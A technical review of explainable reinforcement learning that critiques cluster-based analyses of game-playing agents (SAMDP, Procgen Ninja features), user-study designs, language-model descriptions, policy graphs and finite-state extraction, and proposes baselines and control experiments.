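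The bigger problem is that the evaluators saw clips that were already grouped and described, and they rated only statements favourable to the method. People tend to agree with such statements, especially when nothing they see suggests an alternative.

They also had nothing to compare the clusters with. In FruitBot the robot always moves along the bottom of the screen towards the next wall, so even a random selection of clips would look fairly consistent. Clusters based on raw pixels might look more consistent still. If random groups had scored 3.9, FruitBot's 4.10 would mean very little. The study included neither kind of group, so its ratings show that people found the descriptions acceptable, but they don't show that the agent's features produced better groups than a simpler method would.

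### Questions with a right answer

Ratings of understanding can be badly misleading. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of four agents trained to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. 100 people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and were asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

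| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but they did little better than chance with the descriptions. Even when they were "very confident" in an answer based on one, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They rated the reward forecasts lowest for understanding, but their accuracy with them was second-highest. For cluster analysis, the success of the videos is mildly encouraging, since clips from a cluster also show the agent in similar situations. But the results are a strong reason not to rely on the statement that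 the skills "aid in understanding".

An odd-one-out test would measure whether people can see what the clips in a cluster have in common. In each question, the participant watches five clips, four from one cluster and one from another, and picks the odd one out. Someone who guesses should get about eight of 40 questions right, and 14 correct answers would be good evidence of a visible difference. The odd clip should come from a neighbouring cluster and look similar to the others, or the test will be too easy. Participants should also do the test with random and pixel-based clusters.

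Researchers can test the descriptions by asking people to sort clips they have not seen before under the eight labels. If the clips come equally from all clusters, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The results would show whether people can tell FruitBot's clusters 2 and 7 apart.

Predicting the agent's behaviour is more demanding. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking people to predict the agent's next action, its next several actions or its overall goal. They note that an explanation in a next-action test must not contain the answer. Many cluster labels would break this rule, because a person who reads "prepares to jump" can predict a jump without understanding the agent. Asking about the next several actions, or where the agent will be in two seconds, is a fairer test of such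 labels.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, run by a different group from the one that invented the clustering module. The researchers showed 29 people an agent in a search-and-rescue game and asked them to predict its next move before and after an explanation. Their best method approximates the policy with a decision tree, then has a language model put the relevant branch into words. With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation. They were 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's states and actions, so those explanations apparently made predictions worse than no explanation did.

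Yet when participants compared the two kinds directly, they had no significant preference. Some admitted in interviews that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but they liked it anyway because it could be true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably identify false statements. An evaluator who agrees that a clip matches its description may likewise be accepting a description that is plausible but does not fit the agent's strategy.

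A control group is useful too. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or none, then asked them to find the causes of an agent's failures. For clusters, the control group could watch the same clips in random order and without labels. Since both groups would see the agent play, any advantage for the other group would come from the sorting and the descriptions.

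### Descriptions written by language models

Zhang and colleagues wrote all their descriptions by hand and hope to automate this. Language models can already summarise an agent's behaviour fairly well if they receive accurate text. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) studied agents that played simple grid games. A rule-based program converted the game data from 50 episodes per agent directly into text, and GPT-4 Turbo used this text to summarise each policy.

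Six experts watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the model's summaries covered an average of 81% of the experts' points, and the experts confirmed an average of 82% of the model's points. One rejected point, that an agent "frequently checks for walls" nearby, was plausible but matched nothing the experts had seen. In a separate study of 192 people, about three-quarters preferred the written summary to a video summary, but they were no better at recognising the agent from it than from the video.

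Language models also tend to describe what a sensible player would do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4 on an agent that explored every room before clearing any rubble. When a more conventional rescuer would have made the same move, GPT-4 described the agent as one. It identified the strategy in none of 20 cases when given examples of play, but in 90% when given the decision-tree branch. This bias is a serious drawback when looking for an agent's mistakes, because the model may describe a flawed habit as the sensible behaviour it resembles.

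Working from video is harder. For *GameplayQA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 3,632 short labels for footage of commercial 3D games, which four graduate students then checked. The students deleted 31.1% of the labels, edited 42.7% and accepted 26.2% unchanged. Some of the edits only corrected the timing, so roughly 42% of the labels kept their original wording. The students also added events that the model had missed, which made up 7.6% of the final set.

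Vision-language models are particularly weak at judging motion. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as players of 20 Atari games and found that they often misjudged how objects were moving. Describing a clip is a different task from playing, and newer models may do better, but a description of a Ninja clip has to distinguish rising from falling. Models are not fully reliable at comparing still images either. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which studied models as judges of an agent's progress, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash which of two images was closer to the goal. The model was right more than 70% of the time on every task, compared with 50% for guessing.

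For Procgen clusters, it therefore makes sense to give the model the recorded actions along with the clips, and object positions if the game's code can supply them. The prompt should include clips from neighbouring clusters, so that the model has to describe how this cluster differs. A second model, given only the eight descriptions, can then sort new clips into the clusters, and a person can review the clusters where its sorting is least accurate.

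## Reading the policy's hierarchy from the clusters

Descriptions of single clusters leave out the order in which the agent visits them. To show this order, a researcher can follow the cluster labels through an episode and draw a graph with clusters as nodes and the agent's moves between them as arrows. These graphs often look as if the agent were working through a series of subtasks, but that is harder to establish, because almost any way of dividing a game into parts produces a graph of this kind.

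### Options and aggregated states

Reinforcement learning formalizes a subtask as an option, also called a skill. An option has three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, the policy the agent follows while it lasts, and the probability of stopping in each state. In Ninja, "run to the edge and jump" could be an option that starts on any ledge and stops on landing.

Zahavy and colleagues combine two existing ways of simplifying a Markov decision process. A semi-Markov decision process keeps every state but replaces single actions with options. The reward for an option that lasts k steps is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

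R = r₁ + γ × r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) × r_k

This makes planning shorter, but it requires knowing the agent's options and doesn't reduce the number of states. An aggregated Markov decision process replaces states with clusters and keeps the individual actions. It has far fewer states, but an episode still takes just as many decisions.

In the semi-aggregated version, or SAMDP, each state is a cluster and each skill is a passage from one cluster to another. Researchers don't have to identify the skills in advance, but this also means the method finds skills in any recording. Twenty clusters allow up to 380 skills, even if the clusters are arbitrary. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts of the clustering method carry over to the skills, and that the model gives little information about what the agent does during a skill.

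Zahavy and colleagues build the model in five stages. They choose the features, cluster the states with time-window k-means, and treat each passage between clusters as a skill. They then estimate each skill's average length, reward and probability from the recording. Finally, they compare models built with different settings and select one.

### Twenty steps, worked through

Suppose a Ninja agent's codes over 20 steps are

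2 2 2 2 5 5 5 3 3 5 5 5 5 3 3 3 7 7 7 7

Twenty labels contain 19 transitions, counted here by starting cluster and destination:

| From | To 2 | To 3 | To 5 | To 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The agent changes cluster in 5 of the 19 transitions, a switch rate of about 26%. Its six stays have a mean length of 20/6, or 3.3 steps. The mean stay is 4 steps in cluster 2, 2.5 in cluster 3, 3.5 in cluster 5 and 4 in cluster 7. The last stay might have been longer if the recording had continued.

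Each transition probability in the SAMDP is an off-diagonal count divided by the sum of the off-diagonal counts in its row. Cluster 2 always leads to 5, and 5 always leads to 3. Cluster 3 leads to 5 or 7 with a probability of 0.5 each, but this estimate is based on only two departures.

The branch at cluster 3 does not necessarily reflect a choice by the agent. The cluster may contain ledges in the middle of the level as well as the last ledge before the mushroom, in which case the branch only shows that the clustering has merged two situations. Random actions can also create branches. The Atari agents took 5% of their actions at random during recording, and a PPO agent normally samples every action from the probabilities its policy assigns.

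Zahavy and colleagues ignored stays shorter than two steps and removed arrows with a probability below 0.1. The probability threshold alone limits each cluster to ten outgoing arrows. The graphs are sparse partly because of this filtering, though they interpret the sparseness as a sign that the agent spends long periods in well-defined regions.

### Choosing among models

Zahavy and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and seven window sizes, which makes 77 combinations. They used four criteria, all of which should be low:

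- The value error is ‖v − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v‖, where v is the DQN's average value estimate for each cluster and v_SAMDP is the value calculated from the model.
- Inertia is the k-means objective, the sum of squared distances from the states to their cluster centres.
- The intensity factor is the number of transitions between clusters divided by the number within them. In the Ninja example it is 5/14, or 0.36.
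- Entropy measures how unpredictable the next cluster is, weighted by cluster size: −Σ |C_i| Σ P_ij × log P_ij. In the example only cluster 3 has more than one exit, and it contains five states, so the entropy is 5 × log 2, or about 3.5.

Baram and colleagues define the intensity factor in the opposite direction, so in their paper higher is better. To combine the four criteria, the researchers ranked all the models on each one and compared the top entries, then the top two, and so on, until one model appeared in all four lists. The criteria conflict because small windows improve inertia and large ones improve the intensity factor.

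As a significance test, Zahavy and colleagues built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none beat the chosen model on any criterion. This test is very easy to pass. If each state goes into one of 20 clusters at random, the label changes at about 95% of steps, and the clusters are as spread out as the whole dataset. Any clustering that groups similar frames, even one based on raw pixels, would do much better. A more useful comparison would keep the lengths of the stays in each cluster but move the boundaries between stays to random times.

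The value error also depends on a formula that all three papers on the method print incorrectly. Zahavy and colleagues, Baram and colleagues, and Ben Zrihem and colleagues give the model's value as (I + γ^k P)⁻¹ r. The Bellman equation requires the value of a cluster to equal the reward for the next skill plus the discounted value of the cluster it leads to:

v = r + γ^k P v, and therefore v = (I − γ^k P)⁻¹ r

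Here r lists the expected reward for the next skill from each cluster, I is the identity matrix, and γ^k P is the transition matrix with each entry multiplied by γ to the power of that skill's length.

Suppose the agent alternates forever between two clusters, and each transition takes ten steps and brings a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, γ¹⁰ is about 0.904, so each cluster has a value of 1/(1 − 0.904), or about 10.5. With the plus sign, the value is 1/1.904, or about 0.53, which is less than the reward for the first transition alone. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the papers report that the model's values agree closely with the DQN's. Anyone who reimplements the method should use the minus sign.

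### What the Atari graphs showed

Zahavy and colleagues first illustrated the model with a small maze, in which an agent walks to a ball and returns to its starting point. The two routes overlap, so clusters based on position mix states from both. The researchers therefore mirrored the return journey by replacing the horizontal position x with 2L − x, where L is the width of the maze. In a maze 10 units wide, an agent at (3, 4) keeps those coordinates on the way out but is recorded at (17, 4) on the way back. The clusters then matched the agent's skills. This result depended heavily on the features, which the researchers designed by hand because they knew about the two journeys. Their larger claim is that a DQN learns such features by itself.

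The best-known evidence came from Breakout. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball can destroy bricks from above. In three clusters on the t-SNE map, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once it entered these clusters, it stayed among them until it finished the tunnel, and it always left through one small region of the map. Zahavy and colleagues identified this as an option with a clear end. The automatic SAMDP recovered most of the same structure.

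The exit is one-way because bricks do not come back while the agent is on the same screen, so a state with a finished tunnel can never turn back into one without a tunnel. Any clustering that reflects the missing bricks would show the same exit, whatever policy the agent followed to dig the tunnel.

Another Breakout cluster contains states in which an emulator bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent gave these states high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the features reflect the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. The high values do suggest the network had learned what usually follows. The separate cluster is weaker evidence, since a ball above an almost intact wall also looks unusual.

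In Seaquest, the agent's behaviour depended on whether it had a diver aboard. With a diver, it kept shooting until its oxygen was nearly gone, then surfaced to refill. Without one, it rose close to the surface as its oxygen fell but did not surface completely, since it would have lost a life by doing so. This is better evidence of a policy with distinct modes, because similar oxygen levels lead to different behaviour. The analysis also revealed weaknesses in the policy. The agent sometimes refilled while it still had plenty of oxygen, sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies, and never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six.

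The Pacman agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order (bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left) and at very regular times. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that it had learned a policy based on location. The clusters also showed that the agent assigned a lower value to states in which the occasional 100-point bonus box was visible. This was a side effect of DQN training, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1.

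### Tests on held-out episodes

A graph may describe the episodes it was built from but fail on others. To check this, Zahavy and colleagues split their episodes into training and test sets. They used the training set to find which transition out of each cluster had the highest expected value, then compared these choices with the transitions in the highest- and lowest-scoring test episodes. The choices correlated more strongly with the transitions in the highest-scoring episodes.

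This shows that the model contains some information about what leads to a good score, which is different from predicting what the agent will do next. The test episodes were also not very new, because Atari games have fixed layouts.

The researchers then used the model as an alarm. They built it from 100 episodes and estimated separate transition probabilities from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. During each of 60 test episodes, they mapped every state to its nearest cluster and tracked which set of probabilities made the agent's transitions more likely. When the low-scoring set became the more likely one, they "ejected", the idea being that a human or another program would take over at that point. Baram and colleagues give the average scores:

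| Game | All test episodes | Episodes without an alarm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

These differences in average score, which the papers call performance gains, come from leaving out the episodes that set off the alarm. If 20 of the 60 Breakout episodes set it off, for instance, those 20 would have averaged only 79 points. So the alarm picks out weak episodes, but because nobody took over from the agent, the experiment cannot show how much a human would have improved them. A good baseline would be a simpler alarm that goes off when the DQN's own value estimate falls.

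The procedure also calculates the features before it splits the episodes into training and test sets. If those features were t-SNE coordinates, as in the main Atari analysis, the test states affected the map. A live version would need a map that can place new states, such as the FDR network's.

### Ninja episodes divided by code

Zhang and colleagues show three Ninja episodes divided wherever the code changes, and the agent behaves similarly under the same code in each episode. They write that this reveals the hierarchical structure of the policy.

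In one of their examples, the agent is in cluster 5 and about to jump to a lower ledge. When a higher, safer ledge comes into view, the code changes to 3 and the agent prepares to jump up instead. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a change of strategy. A simpler explanation is that the code changed because the picture did. The module calculates each code from the current state's features alone, so the code cannot record a plan the agent made earlier.

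In hierarchical reinforcement learning, as Saulières describes it, a high-level policy chooses among several low-level policies, each trained for a subtask. The module has no such high-level policy, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems could use the code to select longer courses of action. Dividing an episode by code lists the kinds of situation the agent encountered. This helps with tasks such as finding every high jump in a long recording, but it is not evidence that the policy has two levels.

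Zhang and colleagues make one stronger claim, that an observer can anticipate a jump to a higher ledge when a state falls into cluster 3. This would need to be tested in new levels by comparing the observer's predictions with guesses based on the picture alone.

### Policy graphs from readable features

Other researchers build similar graphs without using the network's features. Saulières classes these as surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate the agent, and lists nine that are graphs. A surrogate is informative only to the extent that it agrees with the agent.

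Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start with features that people can already read, such as "has item 4". Their algorithm groups states by the agent's action, then splits each group by the feature that makes the most difference to the states' values. For a yes-or-no feature f, the importance is

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. If half the states have the feature, and the averages are −8 without it and −4 with it, the importance is −4 × 0.5 = −2. The algorithm ignores the sign and keeps splitting until no feature exceeds a threshold, which was 1 in the experiments. The final groups become the nodes of an abstract policy graph.

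Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task in which making one item may use up others. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. They built each graph from half of the non-terminal states and used it to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct when the task was deterministic. When outcomes were partly random, accuracy fell steadily with the number of steps, without a sudden drop. The graphs stayed small as the task grew from 32 states to more than a billion.

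This is a stronger test than anything in the Atari work because it concerns the agent's future actions, but the setting was much easier. The policies came from exact planning rather than deep reinforcement learning, and every state was already a list of yes-or-no facts. A program would first have to extract such facts from a Ninja picture.

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) needed fewer than 500 recorded time steps. Its clustering method trains a decision tree to tell real states from artificial points scattered evenly through the same space, so its branches enclose the regions where real states are dense. Cutting the tree higher gives fewer clusters. The program chooses the height using the sum of an error in the predicted values, the average entropy of the agent's actions within a cluster, and a penalty for each extra cluster. It then labels the clusters with phrases the user has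 supplied, such as "car moves right".

The tree is a hierarchy only of descriptions, because small clusters fit inside larger ones whether or not the agent's policy has levels. The printed formula for the value error is also flawed. It leaves the reward the agent earns in a cluster out of that cluster's predicted value, so even a perfect model would have an error in a game with rewards.

McCalmon and colleagues tested CAPS on five tasks, with both PPO and DQN agents, and found it about as accurate as the methods of Topin and Veloso and of Zahavy and colleagues. In a user study, people given CAPS graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. Most of that gap may come from CAPS's labels, since the nodes in Topin and Veloso's graphs, as McCalmon and colleagues note, have no descriptions in words. Adding the same kind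 of labels to all three methods' graphs would show whether CAPS's clusters are any better.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues later developed CAPS further in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023). *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes graphs that store the probability of each action in each abstract state, as well as the probability of each next state. A researcher can run such a graph as a policy and compare its score with the agent's. An SAMDP can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify the actions within a skill. The 2025 network of codes by Rishav and colleagues is closely related to policy graphs.

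### State machines from recurrent agents

A recurrent agent could use its memory to keep track of its current subtask even when the screen doesn't show which one it is. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained two small networks to make this memory readable. The networks compress the agent's memory and its observations into short lists of −1s, 0s and 1s, then reconstruct the originals from those lists. The researchers then inserted these networks into the agent and, where necessary, trained it further to match its original action probabilities.

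The agent now passes through a finite number of memory states. Recording the transitions between them gives a Moore machine, in which each state has a fixed action and the next state depends on the current state and the observation. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states. On three toy tasks that required only memory, only the current observation, or both, the method recovered the correct smallest machine in 11 of 12 runs.

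The table gives the Atari results, with ranges across four settings.

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States after merging | Observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

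Fidelity was excellent in four games and poor in two. Koul and colleagues traced the poor results to rare moments that the compression reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first screen. The machine never pressed it, so it missed the half of the score that depends on that step, even though it matched the agent almost everywhere else.

The machines revealed behavior that is hard to see by watching the agents play. The Freeway agent always moved up. The Bowling agent ignored the screen, played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop. In Pong, the observation determined the action regardless of the memory state, so the agent appeared to need no memory.

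Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging equivalent states can hide how a machine works, because it groups scenes that a person would see as unrelated. They kept the larger, unmerged machines and replaced every unbranched sequence with a single arrow, leaving only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They then removed branches one at a time, sent the agent down the most common remaining branch, and restored the removed branch only if the score fell too far.

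In all seven Atari games, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. In Pong, the only real branch depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and either branch won the point. An analyst who saw that branch in a graph might well have described it as a choice between two tactics.

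The two papers' seemingly contradictory claims about Pong can both be true in a deterministic game. One suggests that the agent needs only the screen, and the other that it can do without it. If the agent goes through the same sequence every time, each step has its own picture, so either the picture or the step number is enough to determine the next action.

These results depend on the games being deterministic. In Lunar Lander, which involves chance, 184 of 195 decision points remained in one machine. In Atari games with added randomness, the machines for different episodes had few states in common, and Danesh and colleagues could not simplify them enough to make them readable. An agent also cannot succeed in a new Procgen level by repeating a memorised sequence. The DQNs of 2016 had to cope with their own random actions too, so the findings do not show that those agents ignored the screen.

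### Long stays without levels

The main objection to reading a hierarchy from clusters is that consecutive frames resemble each other and usually have similar features, so the agent tends to stay in one cluster for a while, whatever its policy. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, is an extreme case because the policy of Koul and colleagues' agent consists of a single action. Suppose a crossing takes 80 steps and the clusters divide the road into eight equal strips. The agent stays in each for ten steps, so the switch rate is 7/79, or about 9%. Every cluster leads only to the next, so the entropy is zero. This graph is tidier than the one from the Ninja example, and someone could label its nodes "enters the road" or "nears the far side", even though the policy has no such stages.

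The 2016 procedure makes this problem worse. Its time window lengthens stays in a cluster, its cleaning step removes short stays, and two of its four selection criteria favour models with few, predictable transitions. Long stays and few transitions between clusters are therefore not evidence of a hierarchy.

Graphs could still pass more demanding tests, such as predicting behaviour in new episodes. A researcher could estimate the transition table from one set of Ninja levels, then use it to forecast the next cluster and the agent's next twenty actions in other levels. These forecasts should beat those from clusters of raw pixels with equally long stays, and those from the features of an untrained network, whose switch rates Zhang and colleagues did measure. Freeway's tidy graph would fail this test because the cluster label would add nothing to a forecast of the next action.

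Testing whether the previous cluster improves the forecast can also show whether the graph needs more nodes. The published Ninja agent has no memory, so if its route into cluster 3 helps to predict where it goes next, that cluster must contain situations that the agent treats differently.

The other test is whether the agent has a persistent internal state. An agent following an option should be able to act differently in the same situation depending on which option it started. The Ninja agent cannot do this, because the same picture always gives it the same action probabilities. A DQN cannot do it either, except through differences in the last few frames it receives as input. If such agents follow subtasks, the information about the current subtask has to be in the game itself, as with the half-dug tunnel in Breakout and the oxygen bar in Seaquest. Their graphs can summarise behaviour well,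 but should be called hierarchies only to the extent that they predict it.

Recurrent agents can meet the stricter standard. The Bowling agent's memory tracked the agent's position in an opening sequence and then in a loop, without relying on the screen. This hierarchy is very modest, but it comes from the agent itself.

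## Checking that the clusters come from the agent and not from the method

Freeway's tidy graph came from a policy with a single action, so much of the structure that a cluster analysis finds can come from the game and the clustering method. The Atari researchers clustered the features of agents that had finished training. The module of Zhang and colleagues trains along with the agent and can change the features it clusters, which makes the module itself another possible source of the structure.

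*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding* (2022) added vector quantisation to an agent's training to make its features cluster better. Clusters in such an agent show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that an agent trained without it would form the same groups.

### What the clustering loss rewards

The FDR loss compares the similarities among the features, p, with the similarities on the map, q. Zhang and colleagues write it as a cross-entropy, which has two parts:

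−Σ p_ij × log q_ij = Σ p_ij × log(p_ij / q_ij) − Σ p_ij × log p_ij

The first part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in t-SNE. The second is the entropy of p, which is high if all pairs of states are equally similar and low if a few pairs account for nearly all the similarity.

For example, four states form 12 ordered pairs. If all the pairs are equally similar, each has a p of 1/12 and the entropy is log 12, or 2.48. If the states form two tight pairs that lie far apart, four of the ordered pairs each have a p of 1/4 and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. A perfect map has a divergence of zero in both cases, but its cross-entropy is 1.1 lower in the second.

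The entropy term makes no difference if training can change only the map, because p is then fixed. If gradients reach the encoder, training can also lower the loss by bunching the features together. The paper's appendix defines the loss as the divergence alone, without the entropy term that makes this possible. The code that Zhang and colleagues released uses the cross-entropy and has no stop-gradient between the encoder and the loss.

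Suppose one state's similarities to three others are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, both in the features and on the map. The divergence is zero, so a loss consisting only of the divergence would leave the features unchanged. If the encoder moves the first neighbour closer, the feature similarities might become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 while the map stays the same. The divergence rises to 0.04, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.64 to 0.43. The released loss therefore pushes the encoder to exaggerate the neighbourhoods already on the map. The map then adapts to the new features, and the process can continue until it conflicts with the PPO loss.

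Training on the divergence alone would also bias the features, because the encoder can reduce the divergence by making them easier to draw on a plane. For instance, it can flatten four equally distant groups into a square.

However, the encoder can lower the entropy without forming tighter groups, just by making all its features larger, because the similarity curve has a fixed width. Take a state with one neighbour at a distance of 1 and two at a distance of 3. The near neighbour has about 94% of the total similarity. Doubling every distance raises its share to more than 99.9%, although the arrangement of the states has not changed.

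The weight of 500 on this loss also has less effect than its size suggests, because the code divides the sum by the number of entries in the similarity table. With 2,048 states in a batch, the effective weight on each state's average cross-entropy is 500/2,048, or about 0.24. Going from 2,048 equally similar states to eight tight groups of equal size would lower the total loss by about 0.5. The formula shows which way training can push the features, but finding out how far they move requires measuring trained agents.

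### Defaults that sharpen the map

The released code's default settings differ from the published description of the module, and some of the differences affect how separate the clusters look. The training script can override the defaults, so anyone repeating the work should check the values it passes.

The biggest difference between the published description and the code is in the similarity curves. The published description uses 20 degrees of freedom for both the features and the map. The code's default for the map is 1, which gives the curve that t-SNE uses and stretches moderate distances. Ignoring the normalisation, feature distances of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to map distances of about 0.8, 2.4 and 7.0, so the farthest state goes from three times as far away as the nearest to more than eight times. The zero-loss theorem assumes matching curves, so it does not cover this setting.

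The code also includes the commitment loss, with a default β of 0.25. After averaging, this adds 0.125 times the squared distance between a state's point and its centre. This term is substantial next to an FDR weight of 0.24, and its gradient also reaches the encoder. With these defaults, the losses come close to rewarding clear gaps on the map directly.

The program divides the code by the number of centres before adding it to the features, so the code changes the head's input less than the published formula implies. If two otherwise identical states have codes 0 and 7, their inputs to the head are 14 apart instead of 112. The code can still influence the policy.

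The control factor also differs from the published one. It is zero for the first 49 rounds of play, or about 800,000 steps at the benchmark's settings. After that, it equals the average score divided by 80% of the top score, capped at 1. A Ninja agent that averages 8 therefore trains with the clustering losses at full strength. This schedule protects the policy early in training, but researchers usually analyse the features from the end of training, when the losses have the most influence.

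### The stop-gradient experiment

To address the concern about joint training, Zhang and colleagues used a stop-gradient to keep the clustering losses from changing the encoder, then compared the resulting clusters with the usual ones. The stop-gradient clusters had similar meanings but blurrier boundaries.

The clusters kept similar meanings when the losses could no longer reach the encoder, so the losses probably did not create distinctions such as the one between approaching a wall and passing through a gap. The boundaries became blurrier, however, which suggests that joint training supplies some of the separation. A researcher can therefore trust what a cluster contains more than its separation from other clusters on the map.

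The researchers judged both results by eye, and someone who already knows the usual eight descriptions may find them again in a blurrier map. Two measurements would make the comparison more reliable. The blur could be measured by the share of states that are almost as close to a second cluster centre as to their own, say within 20%. People could also sort unseen clips using the original descriptions, without knowing which agent produced each clip, to measure the share they sort correctly.

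A stop-gradient on the losses also leaves the code's route into the head open. Comparing the following versions would separate the two influences:

| Version | Clustering losses can change the encoder | Head receives the code |
|---|---|---|
| Module as released | Yes | Yes |
| Module with a stop-gradient | No | Yes |
| Module without the code in the head | Yes | No |
| Plain PPO, clustered after training | No | No |

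The last version matters most to a researcher who wants to know how ordinary agents organise states. Zhang and colleagues' repository has a separate command for training plain PPO in the same games, which makes this comparison easy to set up. The researcher would record the plain agent's features in a fixed table, then train an FDR network and a codebook on it.

The evidence so far on plain PPO is less favourable. Zhang and colleagues plotted its features with t-SNE and found no clear clusters. Because t-SNE tends to exaggerate groups, this result is more informative than clear clusters would have been. It is consistent with the view that joint training creates much of the visible separation.

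The t-SNE map isn't conclusive, though. A badly chosen perplexity can scatter a real group, and features can be organised by meaning without any gaps, like the colours of a rainbow. In that case, k-means would still divide plain PPO's features into regions that people could describe. The stop-gradient result and the t-SNE map are compatible if PPO arranges states in a meaningful but mostly continuous way and the module sharpens the borders between groups.

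### Trained and untrained agents

A cluster analysis needs a null case, a version of the experiment without the supposed cause. If the clusters come from what the agent learned, an agent that has learned nothing should give a clearly different result.

Zhang and colleagues measured the switch rates of trained and untrained agents in FruitBot, Jumper and Ninja. In Ninja, the rate was 0.268 for the trained agent and 0.271 for the untrained one, so their average stays in a cluster were about 3.73 and 3.69 steps. Even with 10,000 independent transitions in each recording, chance alone would often produce a gap that size. Training evidently does not account for the length of the stays in Ninja, so they are not evidence of learned skills there.

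Training may still have changed Ninja's clusters, because two agents can stay equally long in clusters with entirely different contents. An untrained agent may also visit less varied states, since it acts almost at random and seldom gets far from the start of the level. Its pictures then change little from one step to the next, which lowers its switch rate regardless of the quality of its features.

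The rate also depends on the sizes of the clusters. If each step's cluster were drawn at random according to the clusters' shares s_k, the expected switch rate would be

1 − Σ s_k²

The chance switch rate is 0.875 for eight equal clusters, but only 0.13 if one cluster has 93% of the states and the other seven have 1% each. A measured rate of 0.27 would be well below chance in the first case and above it in the second. A switch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the cluster sizes, and dividing it by the chance rate makes agents easier to compare.

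An untrained codebook may divide points especially unevenly among its centres. In the released code, the eight centres start at random positions inside a square 0.25 wide around the origin of the map. If an untrained FDR network places its points well outside this square, nearly all of them may be assigned to the one or two centres on the near side. Refitting the eight centres with k-means on the untrained network's points makes for a fairer comparison with the trained one.

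A researcher can separate the effect of the features from the effect of the agent's behaviour by recording the trained agent as it plays, then running both the trained and untrained networks on that recording. Any difference between the clusters then comes from the weights. This works for the Ninja agent because it has no memory. The test also takes little enough compute to repeat with 20 random initialisations, which shows how much the result varies among untrained networks.

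### Random networks and raw pixels

An untrained network is a stricter baseline than it may seem, because even with random weights, its convolutions usually produce similar features for similar pictures. Clusters from 20 such networks show how much structure comes from the architecture and the game without any learning.

The simplest baseline leaves out the network and clusters the raw pixels. The researcher reduces the pictures with PCA and divides the states into eight groups with k-means. In Ninja these groups will probably follow the background, which covers most of the screen, while a bomb covers only a few pixels. This makes the baseline easy to beat. A version that is harder to beat first shrinks the pictures and removes the typical colours of each background, so that ledges and walls have more influence. Features from a network trained on ordinary photographs would be harder still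 to beat, since such a network can recognise shapes without having learned anything about Ninja.

All the baselines need the same recording, number of clusters and test as the agent's clusters. Suppose the test is to predict the trained agent's action ten steps ahead in unfamiliar levels, rather than to judge how neat the clusters look, and always guessing the agent's most common action is right 40% of the time. If pixel clusters raise this to 47%, clusters from random networks to between 45% and 49%, and the agent's own clusters to 50%, training has contributed very little. If the agent's clusters reach 60%, the pictures and the architecture don't explain the gap.

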